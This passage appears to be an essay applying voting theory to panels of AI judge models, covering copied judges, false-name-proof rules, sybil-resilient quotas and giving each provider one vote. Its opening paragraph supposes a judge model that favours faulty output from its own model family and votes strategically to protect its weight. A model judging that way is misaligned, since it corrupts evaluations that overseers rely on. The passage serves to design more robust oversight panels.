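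The experts in these models also have no interest in the current verdict, whereas judges in Moulin's theory do. Suppose a judge wants a faulty query from its own family accepted, but knows that a test will later reveal the fault. It may vote to reject the query to protect its weight. The designer wants this vote, but it goes against the judge's preference, so the process as a whole is not strategy-proof. Weights based on the truth can therefore be worth having even though they give up Moulin's guarantee. To set these weights, the designer needs reliable outcomes, and many panels exist because such outcomes are hard to obtain.

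### Copied judges

Suppose a panel of five uses simple majority, and three of the judges are the same model under different names. That model decides every item. The result about groups does not prevent this, because the copies form a winning coalition and win by voting honestly. This can happen without deliberate deception, since two services may offer the same model under different labels. Even different models can act partly like copies. Kohli found that nine judges provided only about two effective votes.

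A rule is false-name-proof if no judge can get a verdict it prefers by repeating its vote under extra names. Every extra name enlarges the panel, so this property concerns a family of rules, one for each panel size.

Simple majority cannot be part of such a family. Suppose a panel of five judges needs three votes to accept. If two judges vote accept and one of them adds a copy, there are three accept votes out of six. The copy must not change the verdict from reject to accept, so the quota for six judges must be at least four. If instead three of the five vote accept and a judge that votes reject adds a copy, there are again three accept votes out of six. The copy must not change the verdict from accept to reject, so the quota must also be at most three, which is impossible.

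Fioravanti and Massó (2024), in *False-name-proof and strategy-proof voting rules under separable preferences*, prove that a false-name-proof and strategy-proof rule that can return both verdicts must either accept whenever at least one judge votes accept, or accept only when every judge does. Ullah and Serwadda's unanimous committee is of the second kind, so it is safe from copies. A model can already reject alone, and adding names does not let it override another judge's veto.

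Bonifacio and Fioravanti (2025), in *On voting rules satisfying false-name-proofness and participation*, show that this limitation remains when strategy-proofness is replaced by participation. Participation means that a judge never does better by staying away than by voting honestly. If a judge adds one copy of itself, false-name-proofness ensures that the copy cannot help the judge, and participation ensures that it cannot hurt. With strict preferences, the verdict must therefore stay the same.

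With two verdicts, removing copies one at a time reduces any divided panel to one accept vote and one reject vote, so the rule must give the same verdict for a panel split four to one as for a panel split one to four. A neutral rule would have to give these two panels opposite verdicts. Bonifacio and Fioravanti prove that no neutral rule has both properties, for any number of alternatives. Every rule in Moulin's class can therefore be manipulated by copies or by abstention when the panel's size can vary.

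A random rule can restore neutrality, but it can be less accurate than a single judge. According to Bonifacio and Fioravanti, Conitzer showed in 2008 that even random rules are tightly limited if they must also be anonymous and safe from extra votes of any kind. With two verdicts, the most responsive of these rules follows a unanimous panel and otherwise tosses a fair coin. If five independent judges are each right 70% of the time, this rule is right on only 58.3% of items.

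A less extreme approach is to make the riskier verdict harder to reach. Meir, Shapiro and colleagues (2020), in *Sybil-Resilient Social Choice with Partial Participation*, add virtual votes for the status quo, which for a panel could be reject. One of their examples has three genuine voters and two fakes. Under simple majority, the fakes need only one genuine vote to decide the verdict. Two virtual votes for reject raise the quota to four, so the fakes need a majority of the genuine voters to accept an item. But if the fakes vote reject, the genuine voters cannot accept anything, even unanimously. Meir and colleagues call this a trade-off between safety and liveness, the ability of genuine voters to change the status quo.

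A larger genuine panel can have both. With five genuine judges and two fakes, a quota of five prevents the fakes from getting an item accepted when most genuine judges oppose it, and still lets the genuine judges accept an item they all support. For an odd number of genuine judges, such a quota exists if there are fewer than half as many fakes.

### One vote for each provider

If the designer knows who supplied each model, the designer can give each provider one vote. Suppose one provider supplies three of the five judges and two other providers supply one each. The first provider's three judges take a majority vote, and the panel then takes a majority vote among the three providers. Like the majority of majorities described earlier, this rule is neutral and strategy-proof. It is not anonymous, because each of the first provider's judges has less influence than a judge from either of the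 other providers.

The benefit depends on how similar the provider's models are. The table assumes that every model is right 70% of the time and that different models err independently.

| The first provider's three judges | Majority of all five judges | One vote for each provider |
|---|---|---|
| Three copies of one model | 70.0% | 78.4% |
| Three independent models | 83.7% | 81.9% |

The provider rule raises accuracy by 8.4 percentage points if the models are copies and lowers it by only 1.8 points if they are independent. A designer who is unsure which case applies therefore has good reason to use the rule, especially since models from one provider are likely to share some errors.

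The rule does not contradict the impossibility results because it relies on information from outside the vote. A provider that registers under two names gets two votes, so the designer has to check who is behind each name. Even this check may not be enough, because two companies may host the same openly available model, or one may have trained its model on the other's outputs.

A designer can look for such cases by giving the judges a set of items with known answers and comparing their errors. Two independent judges that are each right 70% of the time should both be wrong on about 9% of items, while two copies that always answer alike would both be wrong on 30%. Difficult items can also make judges that are not copies fail together, so a figure between 9% and 30% does not prove that one judge is a copy of the other. But if two judges make nearly all their errors on the same items, the second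 adds little evidence, and the designer can give the pair a single vote even if they have different names.
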